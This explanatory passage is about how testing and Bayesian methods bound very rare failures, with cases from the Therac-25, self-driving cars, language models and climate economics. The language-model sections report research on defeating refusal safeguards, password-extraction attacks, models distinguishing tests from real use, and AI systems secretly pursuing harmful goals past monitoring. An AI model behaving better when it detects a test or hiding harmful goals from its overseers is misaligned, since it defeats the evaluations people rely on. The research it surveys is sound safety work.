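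They also tested bagging on DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five evolutionary models. For each model, they found the set of trees that contained 99% of the posterior probability. Without bagging, many pairs of sets had no trees in common, and the simplest model's set overlapped with the others by at most 0.2%. With bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Bagging also made results from different halves of the DNA agree much better.

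Posteriors can agree simply because each spreads its probability over many trees. So Huggins and Miller checked the bagged results against the ordinary posterior of their most complex DNA model, which put 99% of its probability on two trees. The bagged posteriors for all the DNA models gave those trees substantial probability. But the ordinary posterior was probably overconfident, according to a measure they derived from bagging.

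The measure compares the variance of the bagged posterior with that of the ordinary one. *Variational bagging* (2025) gives the formula behind it. We can apply this formula to the analyst who assumed a standard deviation of 1. If that assumption is correct, bagging doubles the variance and makes the interval 41% wider than necessary. If the true standard deviation is 3, the bagged variance is ten times the ordinary one, and the bagged 95% interval contains the true average 96% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary interval.

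A ratio well above two therefore suggests that the model is wrong. Huggins and Miller's index is 0 when the ratio is two and approaches 1 as the ratio grows; in this example it would be 0.8. For the whales, it was 0.84 under the most complex DNA model but only 0.23 under the simplest, a value they suspect is too low. Bagging can detect some misspecification as well as reduce its effect, but it takes about 100 times as much computation and gives less decisive answers when one of the models is right. Their theory also covers only independent observations.

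### Stacking

Stacking combines models by choosing the weights that best predict observations left out of the fitting. With 5,034 heads, it gives the 0.6 model a weight of about 52% and the 0.4 model the rest. The combined probability of heads is then 0.5034, whereas weighting the models by their posteriors gives almost exactly 0.6. The combined probability can't fall outside the range of the models, though. If the true probability were 0.7, stacking would put all the weight on the 0.6 model. The weights are not probabilities that the models are true, so a biologist can't use them to determine which tree is right.

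*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) tested stacking on simulated data with the true model left out of the candidates. The predictions varied more than when the true model was included, but were broadly comparable. This was a mild test, because the nine candidate models came from the same family as the true model.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes using stacking to weight candidate statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them.

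A single fuller model can perform better than any combination of models. *To select or not to select* (Riha et al., 2026) reports simulations in which keeping the fuller of two models had better expected performance, over the range of effects considered, than choosing between them, averaging them or stacking them. But the fuller model had the same structure as the process that generated the data, so the simulations don't show what happens when every model is wrong.

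According to the Columbia post, stacking and similar methods need larger differences between models before they can choose confidently, because they don't assume that any of the models is correct. They do assume that existing data are a good guide to future data, an assumption that can fail badly for rare events. Suppose doctors test hundreds of people for a rare disease and find no cases. The left-out observations contain no cases either, so a model in which the disease is impossible predicts them perfectly. In a similar example in the post, stacking gives such a model all the weight, however many observations there are. The post recommends using outside information rather than trusting stacking there, because the observations alone leave great uncertainty about how far the probability is from zero.

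## Safety-critical software: how little testing can show about very rare failures

Engineers who test a program and see no failures don't know exactly how rare failures are, just as doctors who find no cases of a rare disease don't know exactly how rare it is. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, shows what can happen when someone guesses instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, completed a safety analysis in March 1983. The analysts assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and justified neither number. Only eleven machines were ever installed, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal.

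The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-rays needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, and if it stopped in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Engineers later found related software errors in the Therac-20, where the interlocks had kept the errors from hurting anyone.

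The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. Their numbers therefore covered only faulty components and random disturbances. In the total-probability formula, they calculated P(X | A), where A includes the assumption that the program had no errors, and left out the term for when A is false.

AECL remained confident after the first accidents. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. They changed the design and claimed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a machine with these changes overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible, which violated Cromwell's rule. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses within the next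 seven weeks.

### The rule of three

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing, and then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Suppose that all those hours had passed without a failure. If the probability of failure in any hour is p, and the hours are independent, the probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

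n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the test would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound and the formula the rule of three. For 2,700 hours, the bound is about one failure in 900 hours.

To support a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a program would have to run without failing for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. If one of them failed, engineers would repair the program, and the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence about the new version.

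The test hours must also resemble real use. Therac-25 operators could copy treatment data by pressing the return key several times instead of retyping it, and this shortcut contributed to several accidents. A tester who typed every value might never have triggered the fault.

A statistician needs a prior to say that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below a bound, and the rule of three doesn't use one. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. A prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely gives almost the same bound. But other priors that statisticians regard as neutral put more weight near 0 and 1,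 and they can bring the bound as close to zero as one likes. A prior based on the old agent, which caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, gives 0.11%.

### A whole set of priors

If the answer depends so much on the prior, an analyst can at least report by how much. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start from an analyst's own prior, P₀, and consider every prior of the form

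P = (1 − e)P₀ + eQ

where e is the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in P₀, and Q, the contamination, can be any distribution at all.

Under such a prior, an event X has probability (1 − e)P₀(X) + eQ(X). Since Q(X) can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of X ranges from (1 − e)P₀(X) to (1 − e)P₀(X) + e. If P₀(X) is one in a billion and e is one in a thousand, the range runs from about one in a billion to just over one in a thousand. This is the total-probability formula again, with e as the chance that the argument is flawed and P(X | not A) left open. The upper end is very cautious, since it is at least e however small P₀(X) is, even for absurd events such as a dropped pencil destroying the world.

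When data arrive, the analyst updates every prior in the set by Bayes' theorem and reports the new range. For a hypothesis H, the highest posterior comes from the Q that puts all its weight on the version of H that makes the data most probable. Let L be the probability of the data under that version, m their probability under P₀, and h the posterior that P₀ alone would give H. The upper end is then

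[(1 − e)mh + eL] / [(1 − e)m + eL]

The lower end comes from placing all of Q on the version of "not H" that makes the data most probable. If L′ is the probability of the data under that version, the lower end is (1 − e)mh / [(1 − e)m + eL′].

Suppose P₀ puts a program's failure rate at exactly one in a million per hour, and e is 1%. Testing then lowers the upper probability of a high failure rate much faster than the upper probability of a rate slightly above one in a million per hour.

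| Hours without failure | Upper probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 | Upper probability that it exceeds 2 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 0.91% |

Data can also widen the range. If the program fails once in the first 10,000 hours, the upper probability that its failure rate is at least one in 10,000 rises to 27%, while the lower probability stays at zero.

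Berger and Berliner also considered smaller sets of priors, in which the contamination must have a single peak. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) works out posterior ranges for these sets. A smaller set can never give a wider range, but the analyst needs a reason to exclude the other priors. Even with a justified range, people who distrust their models need a separate decision rule to choose what to do.

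### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software engineering, considers all the priors consistent with what an assessor is willing to vouch for. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most a." The method then finds the prior in this set that gives the least confidence, after testing, that the rate is at most some target b. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extended the method to tests that include failures in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The case without failures is easy to derive.

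Let t be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most a, and let b be greater than a. If the failure rate is x, n trials pass without failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The worst prior makes the good outcome explain the data as badly as possible, so it puts all of t at the top of the permitted range, exactly at a. It puts the other 1 − t where the target is missed but the data are as probable as possible, just above b. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence that the target is met:

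t(1 − a)ⁿ / [t(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For small rates, testing multiplies the odds in favour of the target by about exp(n(b − a)).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a company aims for cars that are a hundred times safer and is 90% confident, before road testing, that it has succeeded. It wants 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.11. Dividing the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.747, by b − a, 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, shows that the cars must drive 69 million miles without a death. The classical calculation behind the rule of three requires 275 million.

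| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The requirement falls to zero because the company's prior confidence already meets the standard. For very low failure rates, most of the final confidence has to come from the prior. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program fails at most once in 10¹⁰ hours, and wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The program would have to run for about 95,000 years without failure, according to the formula. Ten years without failure would raise the confidence from 90% to only 90.0007%.

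If the target b is stricter than a, no amount of testing gives any confidence that the program meets it, because the failure rate could still be exactly a. The method also includes no check on whether t is justified, so AECL could have used it with a high t for its 10⁻¹¹. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing t on evidence such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is constant, although companies keep updating their cars during testing. If a program crashes when an internal counter fills up after 20,000 hours, its first 19,999 hours look exactly like those of a perfect program. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites studies that use conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the effect of wrongly assuming independence.

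Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the question. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. The rule of three gives a cautiously high false-positive rate, which puts the chance that she had the disorder below 2%. A false-positive rate of zero also fits the 13,000 results, but it makes the disorder certain. Using a prior based on expert advice, Winkler and colleagues estimated the chance at 5.3%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method that avoids this problem by choosing the worst prior for the quantity the assessor needs.

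### Can a set of priors be too large?

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes that a single unknown rate determines how probable the data are. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel considered much larger sets of priors, spread over whole probability distributions and limited only by a finite number of conditions, such as the value of an average. They found that, under general conditions, the priors in such a set give posterior answers that range as widely as possible, however much data there is, which they call brittleness.

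For example, a prior could give all but a billionth of its weight to reasonable models, adjusted slightly so that they make the exact measurements in hand extremely improbable, and the other billionth to models that predict a disaster and make those measurements 10¹² times as probable. This prior may satisfy every condition and seem to rule out the disaster before the data arrive, but afterwards the odds are a thousand to one in favour of the disaster.

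Such a prior has been tailored to the data, and Owhadi and Scovel admit that their worst priors "look nasty". Limiting how improbable a model may make the data would exclude these priors, but a strict limit also stops the analyst from learning anything, and loosening it enough to allow learning brings back the brittleness.

In the discussion under Owhadi and Scovel's article, David Rohde suggested dividing the possible values into a few coarse intervals. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this restores robustness but sacrifices some ability to converge on the truth. A pass-or-fail test result is about as coarse as data can be, so brittleness is probably a smaller threat to claims about failure rates than to models of precise measurements.

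In a related result, Owhadi and Scovel considered all the data that might arise instead of one fixed data set. They showed that a tiny change to a prior, such as removing all probability from a small region around the true value, can stop the posterior from ever converging on that value. Christian Hennig replied that a Bayesian would avoid such a silly prior. Owhadi and Scovel conceded that this works when the model is correct and the possible parameter values are bounded, since a prior that obeys Cromwell's rule is then robust in this sense. But if the model is misspecified, their results suggest that even a smooth and sensible prior may not be robust.

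They had also observed in an earlier article that Bayesian inference tends to work where people get some outside feedback on its accuracy. Nobody gets such feedback on a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Testing checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, whereas a formal proof can cover every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

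*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses proof instead of testing. Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds them random data to find crashes. Anthropic and Theorem compile the library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn illegal memory accesses into crashes. Their software generates a theorem stating that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq verifies it. There are more than 10 to the power 150 million possible inputs, so no test could try them all. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes.

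Rocq rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude. People still have to trust Rocq, the computer it runs on, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and the theorem's description of what the program should do.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a function that reads data in chunks. It checks each request against the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof that the harness never crashes is correct, but the bug remains. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries, but such harnesses are harder to verify.

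The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test of a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified using the proof checker Lean. In about 106 million runs on generated inputs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every such program relies on, and a way to crash the part of the program that opens archive files, which the agents had never verified. By the rule of three, those runs alone would support an upper bound of about three memory errors in the program's own code per 100 million runs, and only for similar inputs.

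A proof like Anthropic's could not have ruled out the Therac-25's overdoses, for two reasons. The machine's software ran several tasks at once, and some of the overdoses depended on the order in which those tasks changed shared data, whereas Anthropic's model covers only programs that do one thing at a time. The machine could also deliver an overdose without crashing. According to Leveson and Turner, though, the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all. Most computer-related accidents they knew of came from faulty requirements, such as a situation the software wasn't designed to handle. A proof that a program meets its requirements can't correct errors in the requirements themselves.

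### Combining a proof with tests

A proof and a test record can support each other, as the partly independent arguments about black holes do. Suppose an assessor relies on a proof to be 99.9% sure that a program can't fail, but knows nothing about its failure rate if the proof has missed something. After n failure-free hours, the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 0.1% on a single hourly failure rate x. The probability of failure in the next hour is then about 0.001 × x(1 − x)ⁿ. This reaches its maximum of about 0.00037/n when x is about 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one adds little risk.

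After 370,000 failure-free hours, which 42 copies of the software could complete in a year, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most about 10⁻⁹. The proof limits P(not A) to 0.001, and the tests limit P(X | not A), which the collider reports left to judgement. But the risk accumulates. Over the next 370,000 hours, the probability of a failure could still be as high as one in 4,000.

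Developers can limit that exposure by introducing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a proposal for self-driving cars in which a company claims safety only for a limited period ahead and extends the claim as the cars drive more miles safely. The experience needed depends heavily on confidence in the proof. An assessor who is only 99% sure of it needs ten times as many failure-free hours, equivalent to 420 copies running for a year.

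## Language models: forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will never give a dangerous answer. Developers rely on tests instead, but a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while systems in use answer billions a day. If a system gets through 10,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Even a much larger test can miss rarer failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a system that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred.

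Unlike the software in a radiation machine, a language model lets a tester find out how close a query came to causing a failure, even if the answer was harmless. This is possible because the model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these near misses to forecast failures that had not appeared in a test.

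### A line through the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the system gives a particular kind of bad answer, which is often tiny but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put harmful requests to several systems trained to refuse them. The systems refused most requests on the first attempt, but they gave a harmful answer to many more requests within 10,000 attempts than on the first.

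The next step converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory shows that under fairly general conditions the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel, for which

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is large, with a below zero. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

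The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of a bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared it with a log-normal fit, which assumes the scores of all the test queries follow a bell curve. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

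| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query: average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold: average error | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 queries: average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

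### Two tails that fit the same test

A bell curve could also pass through the two points in the example above. It would then give these forecasts for the worst query:

| Number of queries | Straight-line tail | Bell-curve tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4% |
| 1 million | 32% | 13% |

These forecasts differ by less than a factor of three. The gap is much larger for the estimated frequency of really dangerous queries, meaning those that produce a bad answer more than half the time. That frequency is one in 5.4 million with the straight line and one in 700 million with the bell curve. In a deployment of 100 million queries, a developer should expect about 19 of them under the first assumption and probably none under the second. The same test results can therefore make a system look safe or unsafe, depending on the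 tail the developer assumes.

This also explains why the log-normal fit was much worse at forecasting the share of dangerous queries than the worst query. Its error on that share grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, because more data can't give a bell curve a heavier tail.

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the linear trend to continue to billions of queries, which is plausible but untested.

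### When the test lacks the dangerous queries

The most important assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that always defeats the system's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no such query, in which case its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and the line describes only those. Ten million real queries would include about a hundred that use the trick. A better model of the tail wouldn't help, because the test contains no information about the trick.

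Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven language models. In the example they plot, they randomly split one set of prompts into a small test and a larger "deployment", so new kinds of users can't explain the error. Either the tail was heavier than the line allows, or the small test happened to miss a rare kind of prompt.

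Forecasts become less accurate when a system's users change. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum tested a system that had to keep a password secret, using milder attacks than it would face later. The forecast's average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a system and that people find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues found that even harmlessly rewording a query can change its probability of a bad answer by orders of magnitude.

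Schwarzer and Niekum suggest retraining the system until the forecast fits it. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst risk. But when they left out a training safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method also needs training examples of the rare dangerous inputs, which a developer is least likely to have.

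Changing the AI system can invalidate a forecast just as changing its users can. A new version has its own tail, and a new ability, such as using other software, brings new kinds of queries. Some systems can also distinguish tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had one of OpenAI's language models classify records of its behaviour as coming from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. If a system behaves better when it detects a test, the forecast covers only its behaviour in tests.

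### Searching for failures instead of extrapolating

Jones and colleagues built on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studied very small language models on random inputs. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion trials to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

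The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it really is, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Extrapolation did worse. One simple version, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely beat giving the same estimate for every output.

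Importance sampling doesn't require an assumption about the tail's shape, but its search has to succeed. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that the search often finds nothing for the rarest outputs, which gives an estimate of exactly zero and violates Cromwell's rule. They also found that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When underestimates are much more harmful than overestimates, a method that tends to overestimate can beat a less biased one.

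A search also has to start from a known distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton could specify theirs exactly, but nobody can do that for the prompts the public will send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They recommend using the estimates to compare systems, not to predict how often the behaviour will occur in use.

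Williams and colleagues at OpenAI get closer to real use by having a new system write the next reply in past conversations with an older one. They count the bad replies to forecast how often each bad behaviour will occur, then check the forecasts after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The main cause was a difference between the simulation and the real service, not a change in what users asked. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous system, although they were usually better when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

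The failures developers fear most are much rarer than these and may not appear even in a simulation of a million conversations.

### What "very low" risk can mean

Developers also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's AI systems would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They called it "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used almost the same words in a later sabotage report. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its new Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

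The argument for these ratings relies heavily on an absence of evidence. Anthropic's staff test the company's systems and use them for their own work, and they report no evidence of a system secretly pursuing harmful goals. This is reassuring only if they would have noticed such a system, so Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also describes how the company monitors its systems and the systems' limited ability to reason without leaving a readable record.

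Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability that a system has dangerous hidden goals, and thinks checks would expose such goals 90% of the time. If the checks find nothing, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability to about 0.5%. For the probability to fall to one in a million, the checks could miss only about one dangerous system in 50,000. A developer could train 30 systems to misbehave and see whether the checks catch them. If they caught all 30, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 10%, but only for systems that resemble those 30. Given the reader's prior, such evidence could support a probability of about one in 200 that the system has dangerous hidden goals. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, since the system would also have to succeed, but the checks don't measure how much lower.

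The checks have had faults. In April 2026 Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not think they posed significant risks for a system of that ability. According to a blog post on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being less confident in an assessment of an unreleased system because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. The chance that a safety argument relying on such checks contains a flaw is far greater than one in a million.

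Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. They want developers to set out the ways harm could happen and estimate the likelihood of each. Ratings in words avoid the false precision of the 10⁻¹¹ in the Therac-25's safety analysis, and Anthropic did raise its rating when the evidence changed, but such ratings are hard to check. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary that had described the alignment risk of two new systems as "low" when the main text had "very low". Readers can't tell from those words whether the two ratings differ by a factor of two or a thousand. Because OpenAI's researchers had forecast a number, 1.7 cases per 100,000, they could measure its error, which was a factor of 21.

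## Climate change: decisions that hang on the shape of the tail

Estimates of how often a language model gives dangerous answers can differ a hundredfold depending on the tail a developer assumes. In the economics of climate change, the assumed tail can determine whether an analysis supports modest cuts in emissions or giving up almost everything to prevent a disaster. The dispute centres on climate sensitivity, the average warming of the Earth's surface if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled until the climate settles.

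In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity. It judged a value between 2.5°C and 4°C likely (a probability of at least two in three) and one between 2°C and 5°C very likely (at least 90%). It had high confidence in the lower end of the wider range but only medium confidence in the upper end. In 2007 its likely range was 2°C to 4.5°C, and it could not exclude much higher values.

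The upper end is hard to pin down because warming causes more warming, for example by putting more water vapour into the air. Without such feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks supply a share g of the total, the sensitivity is

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

A feedback factor g of 0.6 gives a climate sensitivity S of 3°C, 0.76 gives 5°C, 0.88 gives 10°C and 0.94 gives 20°C. A small error in g changes S little when g is at the low end of this range but greatly when it is at the high end, so a bell curve for g produces a heavy upper tail for S.

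*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity in the IPCC's 2007 report. This gave about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. Weitzman then allowed for the methane and carbon dioxide that thawing soils would release, and assumed a 5% chance that doubling the greenhouse gases added by emissions would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The 2021 range leaves only about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, which suggests that his starting point was too high, but that range doesn't cover the extra gases from thawing soils.

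### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main result, which he named the dismal theorem, starts from an unknown standard deviation and doesn't depend on those percentages. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known average, and economists estimate its standard deviation from n observations. They can't rule out a standard deviation much larger than their estimate, and a larger one makes extreme outcomes more probable. Averaging over the possible standard deviations turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, the heavy-tailed curve that fits share prices better than a bell curve does.

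Far from the centre, the density of this distribution falls as the distance to the power −(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k measures how strongly the prior disfavours large standard deviations. More data make the tail fall faster, but it stays heavy for any finite n. If k is 1, an outcome at least ten estimated standard deviations below the average has a probability of about one in 1.3 million after ten observations and one in 2 × 10¹⁶ after a hundred. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the probability would be one in 10²³.

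The theorem also needs a measure of how much people value consumption. Economists often use the utility function

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is then C^(−η). With η = 2, a common choice, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit grows without limit.

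If y is the logarithm of consumption, marginal utility is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. To get expected marginal utility, we multiply this by the density at each y and add up the results. Under a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the density falls faster than marginal utility grows, so the total is finite. Under the t distribution, the density falls only as a power of y, which is slower than marginal utility grows, so the total is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that it would be worth giving up any amount of present consumption for a little extra guaranteed consumption in the future.

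The infinite total depends on three assumptions. The first is that the prior probability of large standard deviations falls no faster than a power of their size. Cromwell's rule would require only that this probability be above zero, and a prior that met the rule but fell fast enough would make the total finite. The second is that the uncertainty applies to the logarithm of consumption, so a big enough shock can bring consumption arbitrarily close to zero. The third is that marginal utility has no upper limit.

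### Is the tail heavy enough?

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, attacked all three. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) used a simpler model to show that a heavy tail alone doesn't make expected marginal utility infinite. If the probability that consumption falls below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c to the power a, expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least a. The tail therefore has to be heavy in relation to people's aversion to risk.

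To estimate a, Nordhaus collected ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all falls above roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Nordhaus thought this tail was too thin for the theorem to apply, reasoning that with an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But the formula behind that threshold uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent estimated from the data. With the estimated exponent, the threshold is 3, and for the largest falls it is 2.4. Economists commonly use values of 2 or 3 for η, so these data don't settle the matter. The most extreme observations also come from a single country, Liberia. A country in crisis can get help from abroad, but no outside help would be available in a global catastrophe.

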